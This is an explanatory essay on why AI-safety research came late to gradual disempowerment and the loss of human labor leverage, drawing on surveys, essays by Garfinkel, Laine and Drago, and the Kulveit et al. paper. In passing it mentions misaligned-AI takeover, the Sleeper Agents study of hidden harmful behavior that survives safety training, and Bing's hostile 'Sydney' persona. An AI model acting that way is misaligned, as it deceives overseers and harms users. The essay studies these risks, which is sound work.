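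The experts also had more varied backgrounds than the safety and governance researchers in the 2020 survey, and only nine reported working at a frontier AI company. They chose which risks they knew well enough to rate. Eighty claimed expertise in power centralization and 125 in misalignment, so the two estimates came from different groups. When all the experts could choose their three greatest concerns from the full list, 23.5 percent included power centralization, second to weapons and cyberattacks at 26.8 percent.

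A February 2026 poll covered people invited to a summit on existential risk, a group closer to the one Clarke and colleagues had surveyed. Respondents rated whether the community should put more or fewer resources into each danger, from −2 ("much less") to +2 ("much more"). Of the 59 people who agreed to share their answers, 43 wanted more resources for AI-enabled human takeover, such as a permanent authoritarian state. Its average score was +0.78, compared with −0.14 for takeover by misaligned AI.

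| Survey | What respondents estimated or rated | Closest option to lost leverage | Misaligned AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2020, safety and governance researchers | Probability of each scenario, given an AI-caused existential catastrophe | Measurable goals: median of 10–12.5% | Single-agent takeover: median of 10–12.5% |
| Fall 2023, published AI researchers | Concern over thirty years | Automation leaves most people economically powerless: 30–71% substantially or extremely concerned | AI with wrongly set goals causes a catastrophe: 30–71% substantially or extremely concerned |
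| Late 2025, AI risk experts | Chance of catastrophic harm within five years | Power centralization: 18% | About 17% |
| February 2026, summit attendees | Whether to spend more or less | AI-enabled human takeover: +0.78 | −0.14 |

The summit's attendees expected the economic conditions for a loss of human leverage to arrive soon. The median respondent saw an even chance that by 2033 AI could automate more than 90 percent of the jobs in the 2025 economy. The median probability of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 was 25 percent, but respondents disagreed about what disempowerment meant. One did not count a future in which people had lost control as disempowerment if people's considered preferences still had a major influence on it.

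None of these surveys asked AI safety researchers how likely they thought gradual disempowerment was by name. The option for AI-enabled human takeover requires someone to take power, but under the labor-leverage model existing rulers may simply stop needing everyone else. One critic complained that the summit's organizers had invited people with similar views and recommended memos that promoted work on human takeover. An organizer replied that many attendees had already thought about these questions and had probably answered before reading the memos.

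Even without that influence, a vote for more resources would not show which danger people thought more likely. An attendee could think misaligned AI was the greater threat and still want the next researcher to study authoritarian takeover, because so few people were working on it.

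## The labor-leverage argument in 2021 and in 2024

None of the scenarios in the August 2020 survey described people losing the leverage that their labor gives them. Six months later, Ben Garfinkel of the research group GovAI published an essay on that danger, *Is Democracy a Fad?* Readers of the Effective Altruism Forum liked it, but few built on it. In December 2024 Rudolf Laine made nearly the same argument, and by April 2025 he and Luke Drago had turned it into a named series of essays with a list of remedies. The two arguments are so similar that their content probably doesn't explain the difference in follow-up.

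### Why elites accept democracy

Garfinkel started from the historical record. States have existed for about five thousand years, and nearly all of them were dictatorships until about two hundred years ago. Social trends often last a couple of centuries and then reverse. Witch-hunting, for example, took off in Europe in the early sixteenth century, killed tens or even hundreds of thousands of people, and had nearly disappeared by the early eighteenth. Other trends, such as the spread of Christianity, have lasted far longer, so the record alone doesn't show what will happen to democracy.

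Garfinkel used a theory by the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson to explain why democracy spread when it did. According to the theory, elites resist democracy because it gives ordinary people a say over policy, including policy on the elites' wealth. They resist less if they become less afraid of what voters would do or more afraid of a revolt by people who have no vote, and industrialization had both effects.

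Preindustrial elites held their wealth mostly in land, which peasants could easily divide among themselves. A car factory is worth little in pieces, and its owner can threaten to build the next one in another country. Factory owners also gain from some of what voters ask for, such as schools, which produce better workers. Meanwhile, revolt became more dangerous to elites. City crowds could quickly threaten centers of power, and mass armies gave weapons and training to common men, who could also refuse to serve. Long supply chains spread the damage from any disturbance.

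Acemoglu and Robinson's models include a step that Garfinkel's summary omits. A crowd in the capital may be a serious threat for only a few weeks. Elites can promise it schools and land, but they have little reason to keep the promise once the crowd has gone home, and the crowd knows that. Giving people the vote makes the promise believable, because voters can enforce it later. People thus obtain democracy by turning brief leverage into a lasting institution. In an automated economy, that institution would have to survive after people had lost their leverage.

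A simple inequality captures the elites' choice. They concede if

*N* < *q* × *C*

where *N* is what democracy would cost them on balance, *q* is the chance that a revolt succeeds if they refuse, and *C* is what they would then lose. All the numbers below are invented.

| | Agrarian | Industrial | Automated |
|---|---|---|---|
| What voters would take from elites | 60 | 25 | 50 |
| What elites gain from schools and similar spending | 0 | 10 | 0 |
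| Net cost of democracy (*N*) | 60 | 15 | 50 |
| Chance that a revolt succeeds (*q*) | 10% | 30% | 2% |
| What elites lose if it does (*C*) | 80 | 90 | 80 |
| Expected cost of refusing (*q* × *C*) | 8 | 27 | 1.6 |
| Cheaper choice for elites | Refuse | Concede | Refuse |

In the automated economy, elites would concede only if a revolt had more than a 62.5 percent chance of success. If voters asked for no more than they did in the industrial economy (*N* = 15), a chance of about 19 percent would be enough. The result therefore depends heavily on whether machines make revolt hopeless.

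### The valley between industry and automation

Garfinkel described the present as a period between industrialization and widespread automation when conditions are unusually good for democracy. Automation would undo much of what industrialization had done. If machines could suppress protests better than police officers can, elites would have little to fear from a crowd. Strikes and refusals to serve in the army would achieve nothing. Elites would no longer profit from public education, because nobody would need educated workers.

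They would also have more to fear from voters. In a world without work, people would live on investments or welfare, and Garfinkel thought a huge class might have only welfare. Those voters might well demand drastic redistribution, because incomes would be more unequal than now, wealth would have no visible connection to merit, and confiscating it would do less damage to production.

Garfinkel estimated roughly a 4-in-5 chance that in a thousand years, if people and states still existed, a substantially smaller share of people would live in democracies than today. So at least one person in the field had considered the danger and thought it likely. But his estimate rested partly on how rare democracy had been before the last two centuries. One commenter preferred to stay closer to even odds until somebody had checked how long social trends usually last, and suggested building a database of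 them, an idea Garfinkel liked.

His timescale gave readers little reason to hurry. He expected democracy to recede within several centuries, and cited a survey in which the average AI researcher thought full automation would probably be possible within about 150 years. He wrote that the prediction might matter for people trying to improve the future, but he wasn't sure what it implied they should do.

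### Money, talent and the reasons states care

Laine, writing as L Rudolf L (2024), argued in *By default, capital will matter more than ever after AGI* that rich people and companies currently have trouble turning money into results because they need talented people. Talent is rare and hard to judge, and many of the best people care more about their work than about pay. His example was the rocket companies Blue Origin and SpaceX, which have similar numbers of employees but very different records. He also claimed that Blue Origin had been better funded for most of its history, which one reader disputed.

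AI would remove this obstacle. A company that found one AI that was an excellent researcher could run as many copies of it as its computers allowed. Money would then buy results more easily than ever, and people who started without money would lose their main way of gaining influence.

Laine gave three reasons why states have treated people better over the past few centuries. Moral views changed after the Enlightenment, economic growth made generosity affordable, and states needed educated, prosperous and fairly free citizens to compete. AI would make generosity even more affordable but would remove the need for such citizens. People could become irrelevant to a fully automated state, whereas even a feudal lord had to keep his peasants alive.

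Laine did not think poverty was the main danger. By his estimate, if American billionaires' wealth doubled 16 times (about 65,000-fold growth), 1 percent of it could give everyone on Earth the equivalent of $500,000. At one doubling every three months, that would take four years. But the recipients would depend on the givers' benevolence. In his best case, the future looks like a richer and more unequal Norway in which nobody can rise by talent or effort. In his worst case, states and companies put AI ahead of people for so long that humanity dies out.

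Laine also discussed whether AI would make it easier to seize power. The table above doesn't address this, since it covers elites deciding whether to grant the vote, and in an existing democracy they would have to take it away. Laine thought AI armies could make coups easier, because fewer people would have to go along with an order, or harder, because software could enforce rules about who may give one. In an exchange in *All of L Rudolf L's Comments + Replies*, Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the forecast *AI 2027*, replied that both changes would make matters worse. If he is right, established democracies are much less protected than their age suggests.

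### The intelligence curse and its remedies

Drago had noticed separately that an AI economy might resemble an oil state. He told the Limitless Podcast that he and Laine worked in the same office building and began talking shortly after OpenAI announced its o3 model, when artificial general intelligence (AGI) looked perhaps five years away instead of 20 or 50. On 3 January 2025 he published the first version of *The Intelligence Curse*, which he and Laine expanded that April. In the first version, he put the chance of AGI within 1 to 20 years at more than 90 percent and predicted that society would be locked into an outcome within 1 to 5 years after AI became better and cheaper than people at most work.

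The April series added an account of how companies would shed their workers, a process Drago and Laine call pyramid replacement. Companies first hire fewer junior employees, because AI can do the simplest tasks, and stop hiring them as the systems improve. A recession or a bad quarter gives companies an excuse for layoffs. Managers lose their jobs next, then most executives. Any firm that keeps its staff for sentimental reasons loses business to firms that don't. Drago and Laine expect regulation, unions and cautious investors to slow this down, and they think prestige and personal contact will protect some senior jobs for longer.

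Drago and Laine respond to the objection that companies need customers and unemployed people can't buy much. They answer that an economy can serve other purposes. States want territory, companies want to enrich their owners, and a few very rich people may want to colonize Mars. Automated firms could supply these buyers and one another without selling to the public. This is possible in principle, but it would require most consumer businesses to shrink or disappear, and their owners would have reason to prevent that.

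Laine had ended his December essay by admitting that he didn't know how to keep society open to change. By April he and Drago had three proposals:

- **Avert:** build defenses against AI-related catastrophes. These include screening orders for synthetic DNA, monitoring wastewater for new pathogens, using AI to find flaws in software, and alignment research.
- **Diffuse:** build AI that makes workers more productive instead of replacing them, and later give everyone AI that serves them personally.
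- **Democratize:** tie institutions more closely to the people they serve.

The defenses also have a political purpose. Drago and Laine fear that after a disaster, voters would let one authority take control of AI, which would then control most of the economy. For the same reason, they oppose plans to put advanced AI under a single national project.

Their plan to keep workers useful is weaker, because it works only while a person with AI outperforms AI alone. In their account of pyramid replacement, people who stay involved eventually slow the system down and make its results worse. In the long run, their remedy therefore depends on people having the right to own or control AI, and on institutions that protect that right. They concede that institutions alone won't be stable, because the incentives that threaten people would also threaten the institutions.

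### What oil states show

The argument relies heavily on an analogy with the resource curse, and the evidence for that analogy is mixed. Drago and Laine cite the Democratic Republic of Congo, where 73.5 percent of people lived on less than $2.15 a day in 2024 despite an estimated $24 trillion in untapped minerals. But untapped minerals bring a government no revenue, and war has also kept the country poor.

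Studies comparing many countries have reached opposite conclusions. In 2011 the political scientists Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo followed countries over long periods and found that greater reliance on resources did not make them more authoritarian. In 2014 Jørgen Juel Andersen and Michael Ross replied that oil began to hinder democracy only after the 1970s, when many governments nationalized their oil industries. Before that, foreign companies took much of the profit.

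If Andersen and Ross are right, the political effect depends on who collects the money. Private companies run most of the leading AI projects, so a state would have to tax or seize their profits before it could do without its workers' taxes. Drago and Laine expect states to tax these profits. Until then, the companies would have the large income and little need for people, and the oil states are a less useful guide to how such companies would behave.

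Drago and Laine also cite a 2019 study by Masi and Ricciuti, which found that most states became less democratic after discovering oil, while those that were already fairly democratic avoided the damage. Norway is the best-known example. When it found oil, it had been a stable democracy since independence in 1905 and had an efficient, largely honest civil service. It invests its oil income in a sovereign wealth fund now worth more than $1.7 trillion, or over $300,000 per person. Drago and Laine accept that good government can overcome the resource curse but doubt that many countries could copy Norway in time.

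Norway is less reassuring than it looks, because Norwegians never lost their labor leverage. Oil provides about 30 percent of the state's revenue, so most of the rest still depends on an economy in which people work. Norway shows that a democracy can handle a large income its citizens didn't earn, but not what happens when the state can manage without them. The same is true of the other democracies that found oil.

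The Norwegian figure also weakens a warning sign that Drago and Laine propose. They write that the intelligence curse is taking hold when a government's sources of revenue look like those of Norway, Saudi Arabia or Congo. Saudi Arabia gets 75 percent of its revenue from oil, and Congo gets about a third from mining, which is close to Norway's share. Because this measure groups Norway with Congo, it is a weak indicator of how a state treats its people.

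The Gulf monarchies are a closer test, since their rulers could pay for the state without taxing their citizens' work. Eibl and Hertog argue that Oman's rulers were generous because they felt threatened, and this explanation also applies to most of the other Gulf monarchies. Drago and Laine give three reasons not to rely on this. Rulers would still have an incentive to neglect people, they could return to repression once the danger had passed, and AI surveillance and cheap armed drones might make uprisings hopeless. The first two were already true of Oman, yet its public services grew for decades. The third matters most, but oil states can't be used to test it because their rulers still need human soldiers and police.

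Older military history offers some support. Drago and Laine describe a 2024 paper by McInnes and colleagues, *Anarchy as Architect*, which argues that scarce bronze let a small elite of charioteers dominate the battlefield and centralize power, and that power spread out again when plentiful iron made it possible to arm large numbers of infantry. If ordinary people's influence depends on their usefulness in war, autonomous weapons would be a concern even if civilian jobs survived.

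Incentives don't explain everything, however. In a later comment, Laine cited Christopher Brown's *Moral Capital*, a history of the British campaign against slavery. The book attributes much of the early opposition to slavery to Britons' view of themselves as an unusually free people, and less to concern for the slaves' welfare. Laine thought that the norms leaders inherit could similarly limit how they treat people who have no power over them. Such norms are an alternative to leverage, but the people who depend on them cannot enforce them.

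### Whether capital or wages would protect people

People who lose their wages might still live on what they own. But as Beren argued about the landowning aristocracy, owning most of an economy doesn't guarantee that a class will keep its position. Laine was more hopeful, and in his replies to readers he judged it more likely than not that fairly strong property rights would continue. He wanted them to continue because he thought that owning so much at the start was people's main advantage over AI, and that their prospects of survival would be poor if they lost it.

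His readers raised several objections. Kokotajlo thought saving money for use after AGI was a bad strategy, partly because an AI or a government might plan the economy centrally. Lucius Bushnaq argued that a legal share of the old economy would matter little if a group of AI systems became far more productive than that whole economy. Another reader, ryan_b, objected to treating capital as one thing, since the owners of an ice cream truck and a rare-earth refinery would fare very differently. If AI made labor cheap, the largest gains would go to whoever owned the scarcest remaining inputs.

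Even secure property would protect people very unequally. One reader put the world's wealth at $500 trillion, or roughly $62,000 for each of about 8 billion people, but much of the world's population owns far less. Someone with $1 million would own two billionths of the total. That might pay for a comfortable life in a very rich economy, but it would give the owner almost no say in how the economy or the state worked.

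Human labor might also keep some of its value. In the comments on his essay, Garfinkel accepted that automation had so far tended to increase demand for labor, but he used the example of an economy that makes only cheese sandwiches to explain why this might stop. If machines take over cheese-making, demand for bakers rises because people want bread to go with the extra cheese. Once machines make the bread too, no job is left for automation to make more valuable. A commenter replied that specialized AI would stay cheaper than general AI, and that employers would, up to a point, find it cheaper to hire people for tasks that needed general intelligence. The commenter considered mass unemployment a "tail risk", so at least one person in the field judged the danger unlikely.

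Drago and Laine give an example of how low wages might fall. An AI system does one employee's work for $10,000 a year, 20 percent faster and 10 percent better. If the gains in speed and quality multiply, the system produces about 1.32 times as much value, so a human competitor would have to accept about $7,600 a year. The cost of running AI could keep falling, but people would still have to pay for food and housing.

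The effect on wages depends on whether there remain tasks that machines can't do. Drago and Laine reproduce a model by the economists Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh in which wages collapse as the share of tasks that only people can do approaches zero. In another scenario, that share falls sharply and then levels off, and wages drop but later recover.

Good wages would not necessarily preserve leverage, though. Garfinkel accepted that people might always prefer human athletes, therapists and religious leaders, or hire people as a display of wealth. But if machines ran the army, the police and nearly all production, a strike by athletes would give a government no reason to make concessions. Drago and Laine similarly argue that parents may want human teachers, but that a state that gains nothing from an educated workforce has less reason to pay for schools.

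### How readers responded

Garfinkel's essay got a higher score and more comments on the Effective Altruism Forum than Laine's. The forum's *Automation* page, which collects posts on the subject, lists Garfinkel's essay with 36 comments and a score of 167. Laine's essay scored 113 there and drew two comments, one of them an automatic summary.

| | Garfinkel, 2021 | Laine, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Effective Altruism Forum score | 167 | 113 |
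| Comments there | 36 | 2 |
| Expected timescale | Centuries | Years |
| Main question | Why elites would accept democracy | Why states would care about people |
| Remedies | None | None until April 2025 |

The EA Forum page lists 15 posts, 11 of them from about 2024 or later. Only two date from the years between Garfinkel's essay and 2024: a tool for summarizing forum posts and a podcast with the economist Bryan Caplan. The page depends on readers labeling posts correctly, so it may have missed some, but it shows no line of research that began with Garfinkel's essay, although people had discussed its argument.

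Laine found his main audience on LessWrong, where alignment researchers were more likely to read him. His essay drew 109 comments there and scored 310, equal to *Sleeper Agents*, a well-known paper from the same year about AI models whose hidden harmful behavior persists through safety training.

Many of those comments had little to do with leverage. Laine later added a note to the essay complaining that readers thought it was about money or inequality between people, when it was about humanity's position as a whole. His title contributed to the misunderstanding because it sounded like advice about savings. The number of comments therefore overstates interest in the political argument.

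Some readers rejected the whole subject, as the takeover-framing explanation predicts. One LessWrong user was baffled that people on the forum had begun asking how superintelligence would affect the economy. The user thought a superintelligence with the right values would simply create a utopia, and that a year earlier the forum would have considered such questions confused. Another, MondSemmel, thought the default outcome was a single misaligned AI that destroyed the world and ignored property rights. Laine replied that, as far as he knew, his essay had started the trend, and asked why anyone was so sure there would be only one superintelligence.

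Several people in that discussion blamed the change on newcomers who hadn't read the forum's older material. If they were right, the takeover picture lost some of its influence because the audience changed, while many established members kept their views. That fits the framing explanation, but it also means the old framing no longer kept a large audience from taking an interest.

Drago followed up within a week by naming the problem. The acknowledgments in the April series list about 30 people who reviewed drafts, including David Duvenaud, who co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*. Garfinkel had especially thanked one person, the political scientist Allan Dafoe. BlueDot Impact, which teaches courses on AI safety, recorded Drago and Laine's *The Intelligence Curse (Sections 1-3)* for its audio series of course readings.

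### What economists had already published

Economists had done much of the groundwork long before. As early as 1998, Hanson modeled an economy in which computers could do skilled human work. By 2018, Anton Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz had published an analysis of AI's effects on income and employment. They found that labor-replacing technology could make everyone better off if redistribution cost nothing, but that workers could lose if redistribution was costly or limited. They also considered machines that surpass people at everything, and wages too low to live on.

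Alignment researchers rarely built on this work, partly because they distrusted economists on the subject. In a 2025 LessWrong post, *four ways learning econ makes people dumber re future ai*, the alignment researcher Steven Byrnes argued that economists have one set of intuitions about labor and another about capital, and that AGI fits neither because it would be more like a new intelligent species than a labor-saving machine. In the comments, an economics professor agreed that most colleagues assume AI will always be a tool. Another commenter called the post uncharitable and pointed to a growing group of economists who study very advanced AI.

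The complaint that economists model AI as a tool may be fair about many of them, but not about Korinek and Stiglitz, who took full replacement of workers seriously. Drago and Laine also open their account of the intelligence curse with this complaint, although a few pages earlier they use Korinek and Suh's model to support their own prediction about wages.

The economists were also answering a different question. Korinek and Stiglitz asked what redistribution could achieve, and their results left open why a government would redistribute anything to people it no longer needed. Garfinkel had supplied that political part of the argument in 2021. The field therefore had access to both the economics and the politics, and one of its own researchers had read the relevant political science, so a lack of expertise is a poor explanation for the delay that followed.

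### Why the later version led to more work

Laine's December 2024 essay attracted a large audience and a collaborator within days without offering any remedies, so remedies can't explain the initial difference. They may explain what happened later, since the April series gave readers a list of things to build or lobby for. The argument also didn't need a catchy name to attract attention. Drago's January post, which introduced the term "intelligence curse", scored 85 on LessWrong, far below Laine's essay, which had no name for the problem.

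The audience probably mattered more. Garfinkel wrote about the future of democracy, and part of his argument didn't depend on AI. AI risk researchers could enjoy the essay without seeing it as part of their field. Laine put AGI in his title and published on the forum where people argued about AGI daily.

AI had also improved. Drago and Laine report that the best models went from resolving 4.4 percent of a set of real coding problems in 2023 to 49 percent by early 2025, and that the length of tasks AI could complete was doubling every seven months. In 2021 a reader had to imagine machines that could replace office workers, but by 2025 companies were selling early versions of them. Drago recalls that the project began when AGI suddenly looked close, which is direct evidence that this progress mattered, though only for two writers. The two had also started on the idea separately, and Kulveit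 and colleagues published their own version a month after Laine's essay. Such close timing is more likely to come from a shared cause, such as rapid AI progress, than from the influence of any one text.

Shorter timelines cannot be the whole explanation, because researchers such as Carlsmith had studied takeover when AGI seemed decades away. But shorter timelines mattered more for the slower danger, the loss of human leverage. Karnofsky argued for putting off work on automation because people could respond as the harm developed. That argument is strong if democracy declines over several centuries. On Drago's January 2025 timescale, however, people might have only one to five years to respond after AI surpassed them at most work.

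## The Gradual Disempowerment paper and the objections to it, 2025

Drago and Laine argued that states and companies stop looking after people they no longer need. In January 2025 Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas, Nora Ammann, Deger Turan, David Krueger and David Duvenaud published *Gradual Disempowerment*, which gave the danger a name. *Gradual Disempowerment* argued more broadly that culture also stops serving people and that even heads of state and shareholders may lose control. Some readers explained why they did not plan to work on the problem, and their explanations are unusually direct evidence about its neglect.

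### Explicit and implicit alignment

Kulveit and colleagues apply the word "alignment" to institutions as well as machines. In their sense, an economy or a government is aligned to the extent that it gives people what they want. They make six claims:

1. Large systems such as economies and governments currently serve human preferences fairly well, but nothing guarantees that they always will.
2. Two things keep these systems aligned: deliberate human action, such as voting or choosing what to buy, and the systems' need for human work and thought.
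3. If the systems need people less, both of these become weaker.
4. The systems already reward some behavior that harms people, and AI may pursue those rewards more effectively than people do.
5. The systems affect one another, so misalignment in one can make the others worse.
6. If they all drift away from human interests together, people will probably end up unable to command resources or influence outcomes, and perhaps unable to keep themselves alive.

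"Gradual Disempowerment" distinguishes explicit alignment, in which people deliberately steer an institution, from implicit alignment, which comes from the institution's need for people. For example, a law against firing on protesters is explicit, while a general's worry that the soldiers will refuse to fire is implicit. If machines replace the soldiers, the law may remain in force, but the general no longer has to worry about a refusal. A strike depends on both kinds of alignment, because workers call it deliberately but it succeeds only if the employer needs them.

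Labor leverage is one part of implicit alignment, but much of the rest involves no threats or bargaining. For example, a bakery makes bread people like because people have wages to spend, and it would do so even if no customer ever complained.

Kulveit and colleagues think people overlook implicit alignment because nobody has seen a society without it. For the same reason, it is hard to test how much implicit alignment a society could lose before its institutions stopped serving people.

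### The economy, culture and the state

In the American economy, consumer spending makes up about 70 percent of output, and payments for labor have stayed at around 60 percent for over a century. People therefore do most of the work and decide most of what the economy produces. Kulveit and colleagues expect competition to push firms to replace workers with AI, which they can copy cheaply and run without breaks. Employers also owe payroll taxes and minimum wages for people but not for software. Once students expect AI to take over an occupation, fewer of them train for it, which gives employers another reason to automate.

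Wages might not give early warning. "Gradual Disempowerment" uses a simplified model, adapted from Korinek and Suh, in which wages rise at first as automation spreads, then collapse before automation is complete.

The argument about culture is less familiar. Kulveit and colleagues treat ideas and customs as competing variants that need human hosts. Harmful ideologies have often spread, but one that ruined its followers tended to disappear with them. If AI systems write, select and pass on most of what circulates, an ideology could keep spreading even while it harmed its followers.

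One example of a cultural pattern that machines help to spread is "Sydney", a moody and sometimes hostile personality that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, newspapers wrote about it, and these texts became training data for later models. Models from other companies could then behave similarly after a few lines of prompting. Sydney did little harm, and people did much of the spreading, so it is at most a small early case.

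States need people to pay taxes, provide security and run the legal system. "Gradual Disempowerment" uses the comparison with oil states to discuss taxes and argues, much as Garfinkel did, that AI could replace soldiers and police and stop protests before they start. It adds an argument about the legal system, where courts and ministries depend on officials who use their own judgment. If AI drafts and interprets the laws, citizens may need AI to understand their rights.

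### Relative and absolute disempowerment

Relative disempowerment means that people's share of influence shrinks, though they may live better than they do now. Absolute disempowerment means that they struggle to meet basic needs or lose basic freedoms.

| System | Relative disempowerment | Absolute disempowerment |
|---|---|---|
| Economy | People live on investments or state payments while AI makes more of the decisions | AI outcompetes people for land, energy and raw materials, and necessities become unaffordable |
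| Culture | Human art flourishes but has little influence on the wider culture | People cannot follow the culture around them, and it manipulates them |
| State | Elections continue, but officials depend on AI to write and explain the laws | The state treats people as a threat or an inconvenience |

Kulveit and colleagues compare relative cultural disempowerment to the situation of many Indigenous peoples in North America. Modern tools have helped Indigenous artists make more elaborate traditional work and reach more people, yet their cultures remain marginal in the countries they live in.

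Whether relative disempowerment counts as a catastrophe depends on one's values. Kulveit and colleagues call it an enormous loss of human potential even if living standards never fall, because humanity could no longer direct resources to the ends it chose. A reader who cares mainly about living standards could accept the whole economic argument without being alarmed.

### Why correcting one system can weaken another

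A natural objection is that social systems such as the economy and the state can correct one another. For instance, if people lose their wages to AI, the state can tax AI companies and pay everyone an income. Kulveit and colleagues answer that people would then depend on the government for their income, while the government would no longer depend on them for revenue, which would give it economic leverage over them.

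Other corrections have similar drawbacks. A government could protect people from manipulative AI media, but it would need the power to decide what they may see and hear. Giving voters more direct control would help restrain the government, but would also leave it more exposed to any effect AI had had on voters' beliefs. Economic power can also corrupt the institutions that are supposed to check it, as the tobacco industry did when it spent decades using its money to influence policy and public attitudes.

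This part of the argument shows only that the systems can weaken one another. Tom Davidson, who wrote the critical notes *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, asked in a later discussion why systems that start out serving people would not help one another continue to do so. For example, voters could tax AI companies before the companies became rich enough to block the tax. The outcome depends on which system weakens first, which the paper does not model.

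Kulveit and colleagues suggest mandatory human oversight of important decisions, taxes on AI revenue, and AI delegates to represent individual people. They expect limits on AI to serve mostly as stopgaps, since countries and companies that ignored them would gain an advantage. They also emphasize that no one has a "concrete plausible plan" for stopping gradual disempowerment, which could reasonably have discouraged researchers looking for a project.

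### Kulveit's explanation for the response

In February 2025 Kulveit posted an essay on LessWrong about a year and a half of conversations on gradual disempowerment. He described four patterns among thoughtful people who could discuss other AI risks but seemed to avoid this one.

Kulveit used the term "shell games", taken from another writer's post about alignment, for one pattern in how listeners responded. When he said that people might lose their economic power, listeners answered that the state would redistribute income. When he said that the state might stop responding to citizens, they answered that democratic culture would prevent it. If he then raised the problem with culture, they suggested that markets or governments might have a solution. Each answer was reasonable alone, but all of them relied on a system that would also need people less. Kulveit found this pattern especially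 common among people who specialized in one of the systems.

He called another pattern the "flinch", in which a researcher would follow the argument about jobs, then turn to a detail of the economic model or to whether machines would ever give better massages than people. Others said he was retelling Christiano's story of influence-seeking AI, or describing a multipolar scenario.

Alignment researchers often told Kulveit that aligned AI would solve the problem later, and that if AI was not aligned, everyone was doomed anyway. Kulveit replied that the most capable AI will probably come from a large company or a government rather than from someone working alone. By then weaker AI will already have made people less important inside that institution, so the new system may serve the institution's interests instead of people's.

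His fourth pattern was that AI companies, careers and grants reward other work.

Kulveit called the essay a subjective account and said that his co-authors had not agreed on it, although they had sometimes noticed similar patterns. He ended by admitting that he did not know what was really going on. Such evidence is also hard to interpret, because an author whose argument fails to persuade people may mistake their disagreement for avoidance. For example, a person who says "this is Christiano's scenario" may be avoiding the argument or may be correct.

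One LessWrong exchange about the paper supports both readings. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, doubted that humanity would lose control if each AI did what its designers intended, and linked to the objections that Kosoy and Christiano had made to Critch in 2021. He admitted that he had not read the paper in detail. When someone complained that a comment with so little argument was so popular, Greenblatt agreed and downvoted his own comment. But one of the paper's authors defended it, saying it raised an obvious objection that the paper had not directly addressed. A long and detailed debate followed.

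The 2021 dispute about misalignment thus influenced how at least one prominent reader first responded, as the takeover-framing explanation predicts, but that reader still engaged with the argument afterward.

### The reasons readers gave

Readers of Kulveit's essay offered simpler explanations. One told him he was wrong to psychoanalyze people, since most hear a short summary, think the idea is mistaken and move on. This reader had stopped reading the paper after its executive summary, expecting faster AI progress and more concentrated power than it described. The reader held these views only weakly and had not planned to write them down. Many such judgments must go unrecorded, so the lack of written objections before 2025 is weak evidence of how many people had doubts.

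The reasons that readers gave in this and related discussions fall mostly into three groups.

| Reason | Kind of reason |
|---|---|
| AI will improve too quickly for a gradual process | Probability |
| A few people will hold power, so not everyone will lose it | Probability |
| Similar fears about earlier machines proved wrong | Probability |
| The argument is vague about how events would unfold | Probability and tractability |
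| Other risks are easier to start working on | Tractability |
| Nobody can plan social change on this scale | Tractability |
| Some people would keep control, so it is not an existential catastrophe | Framing |
| The convincing versions are really about misaligned AI | Framing |
| Reading and judging such papers takes too long | None of these |

The complaint about vagueness is serious. One reader wanted Kulveit to describe in detail what a state or a democracy might look like in five years, and pointed out that people worried about ordinary alignment had been forced to supply such details. Another critic asked how shareholders would lose their purchasing power, and why no politician would win an election by promising to feed people instead of building statues to AI gods. But any detailed story is unlikely to come true, because it depends on so many uncertain steps. A reader who wrote one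 put the chance of anything even roughly similar at 0.1 percent.

The concept was still loosely defined more than a year later. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) calls for exploratory research toward a formal framework that clearly defines gradual disempowerment, even within military AI.

Limited reading time explains less than it seems to. One reader, who knew the authors, spent 20 to 30 minutes on the paper and still did not find it easy. This reader predicted that making the arguments 50% better would win over few people, while a strong recommendation from someone prestigious would win over many. Yet people in this field had read Bostrom's book and argued about takeoff speed for years. They found time for long, difficult texts when they expected the subject to matter, so a shortage of time mostly makes their first impressions matter more.

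The definition of an existential catastrophe also affected people's priorities. A reader commenting on *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, Mowshowitz's defense of the paper, sided with Greenblatt and another researcher, Fabien Roger, and thought the problem was real "but not really an existential threat by itself". Bostrom's definition might not cover a future in which a few people kept control and fulfilled humanity's potential, even if everyone else had lost their influence. A researcher could therefore think that outcome likely and terrible, yet leave it to some other field.

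The few people who gave probabilities disagreed widely. Kulveit and colleagues quote Critch's 2024 estimate of a 50 percent chance that people gradually hand control to AI in a way that leads to extinction, with four-fifths of that probability falling between 2030 and 2040. In the LessWrong debate, one commenter put the chance of gradual disempowerment or an extreme concentration of power at about 40 percent, and the chance of a direct takeover by scheming AI at about 10 percent. Davidson thought total disempowerment with aligned AI was only a tenth as likely as the main alternatives.

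Part of this gap exists because each person counted different outcomes. Critch counted only paths to extinction, while the commenter included rule by a few people, which Davidson excluded. Lower estimated probability therefore explains why research came late to the disempowerment of everyone much better than it explains why research came late to the loss of labor leverage, which most of these critics did not call unlikely.

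People gave all of these reasons after the argument had been named and set out in a long paper. They were also already paying attention to it, since they were commenting on an essay about it being ignored. Their reasons are evidence of what could have put researchers off earlier, but not of how often it did.

### Careers and missing expertise

Kulveit thought that researchers at leading AI companies had little institutional reason to look closely at the problem. The companies' founders had worried about the technical dangers of AI and about who would control it, and they had planned to win by influencing how the technology developed. It was unclear whether that influence would help if the danger lay in the economy and the state. His example was *Machines of Loving Grace*, an essay by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. The essay described future progress in biology in detail but was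 vague about what would happen once human labor was obsolete.

He saw similar pressures outside the companies. People had built careers, funding and professional networks around other threat models. He guessed that fewer than ten academic economists took the problem seriously, and he thought it was hard to sell in a grant proposal because it spanned several disciplines.

Another participant in the debate about the paper had spent two years asking people at the major AI companies, including founders, what a good future after AGI would look like. Almost none had thought about it much. The closest thing to a plan was a checklist by the researcher Sam Bowman, which included almost nothing about the state or what people would do. Greenblatt agreed that people at the companies were generally not thoughtful about this, but added that careful work on the distant future is hard to do, hard to check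 and not clearly useful. This reason concerns tractability, and would apply even to someone with no career at stake.

Unlike the funder explanation, the incentive explanation does not require a grantmaker to reject anything. People learn one subject, find colleagues who share it and keep going. Kulveit did not describe a rejected proposal or a researcher who lost a job over this topic. The paper's six authors are mixed evidence for the incentive explanation. Krueger had already co-written the 2020 agenda with Critch, so a career in AI safety did not rule out this kind of work. But none of the six listed a frontier AI company as an affiliation, which the incentive explanation would predict, although six people are a very small sample.

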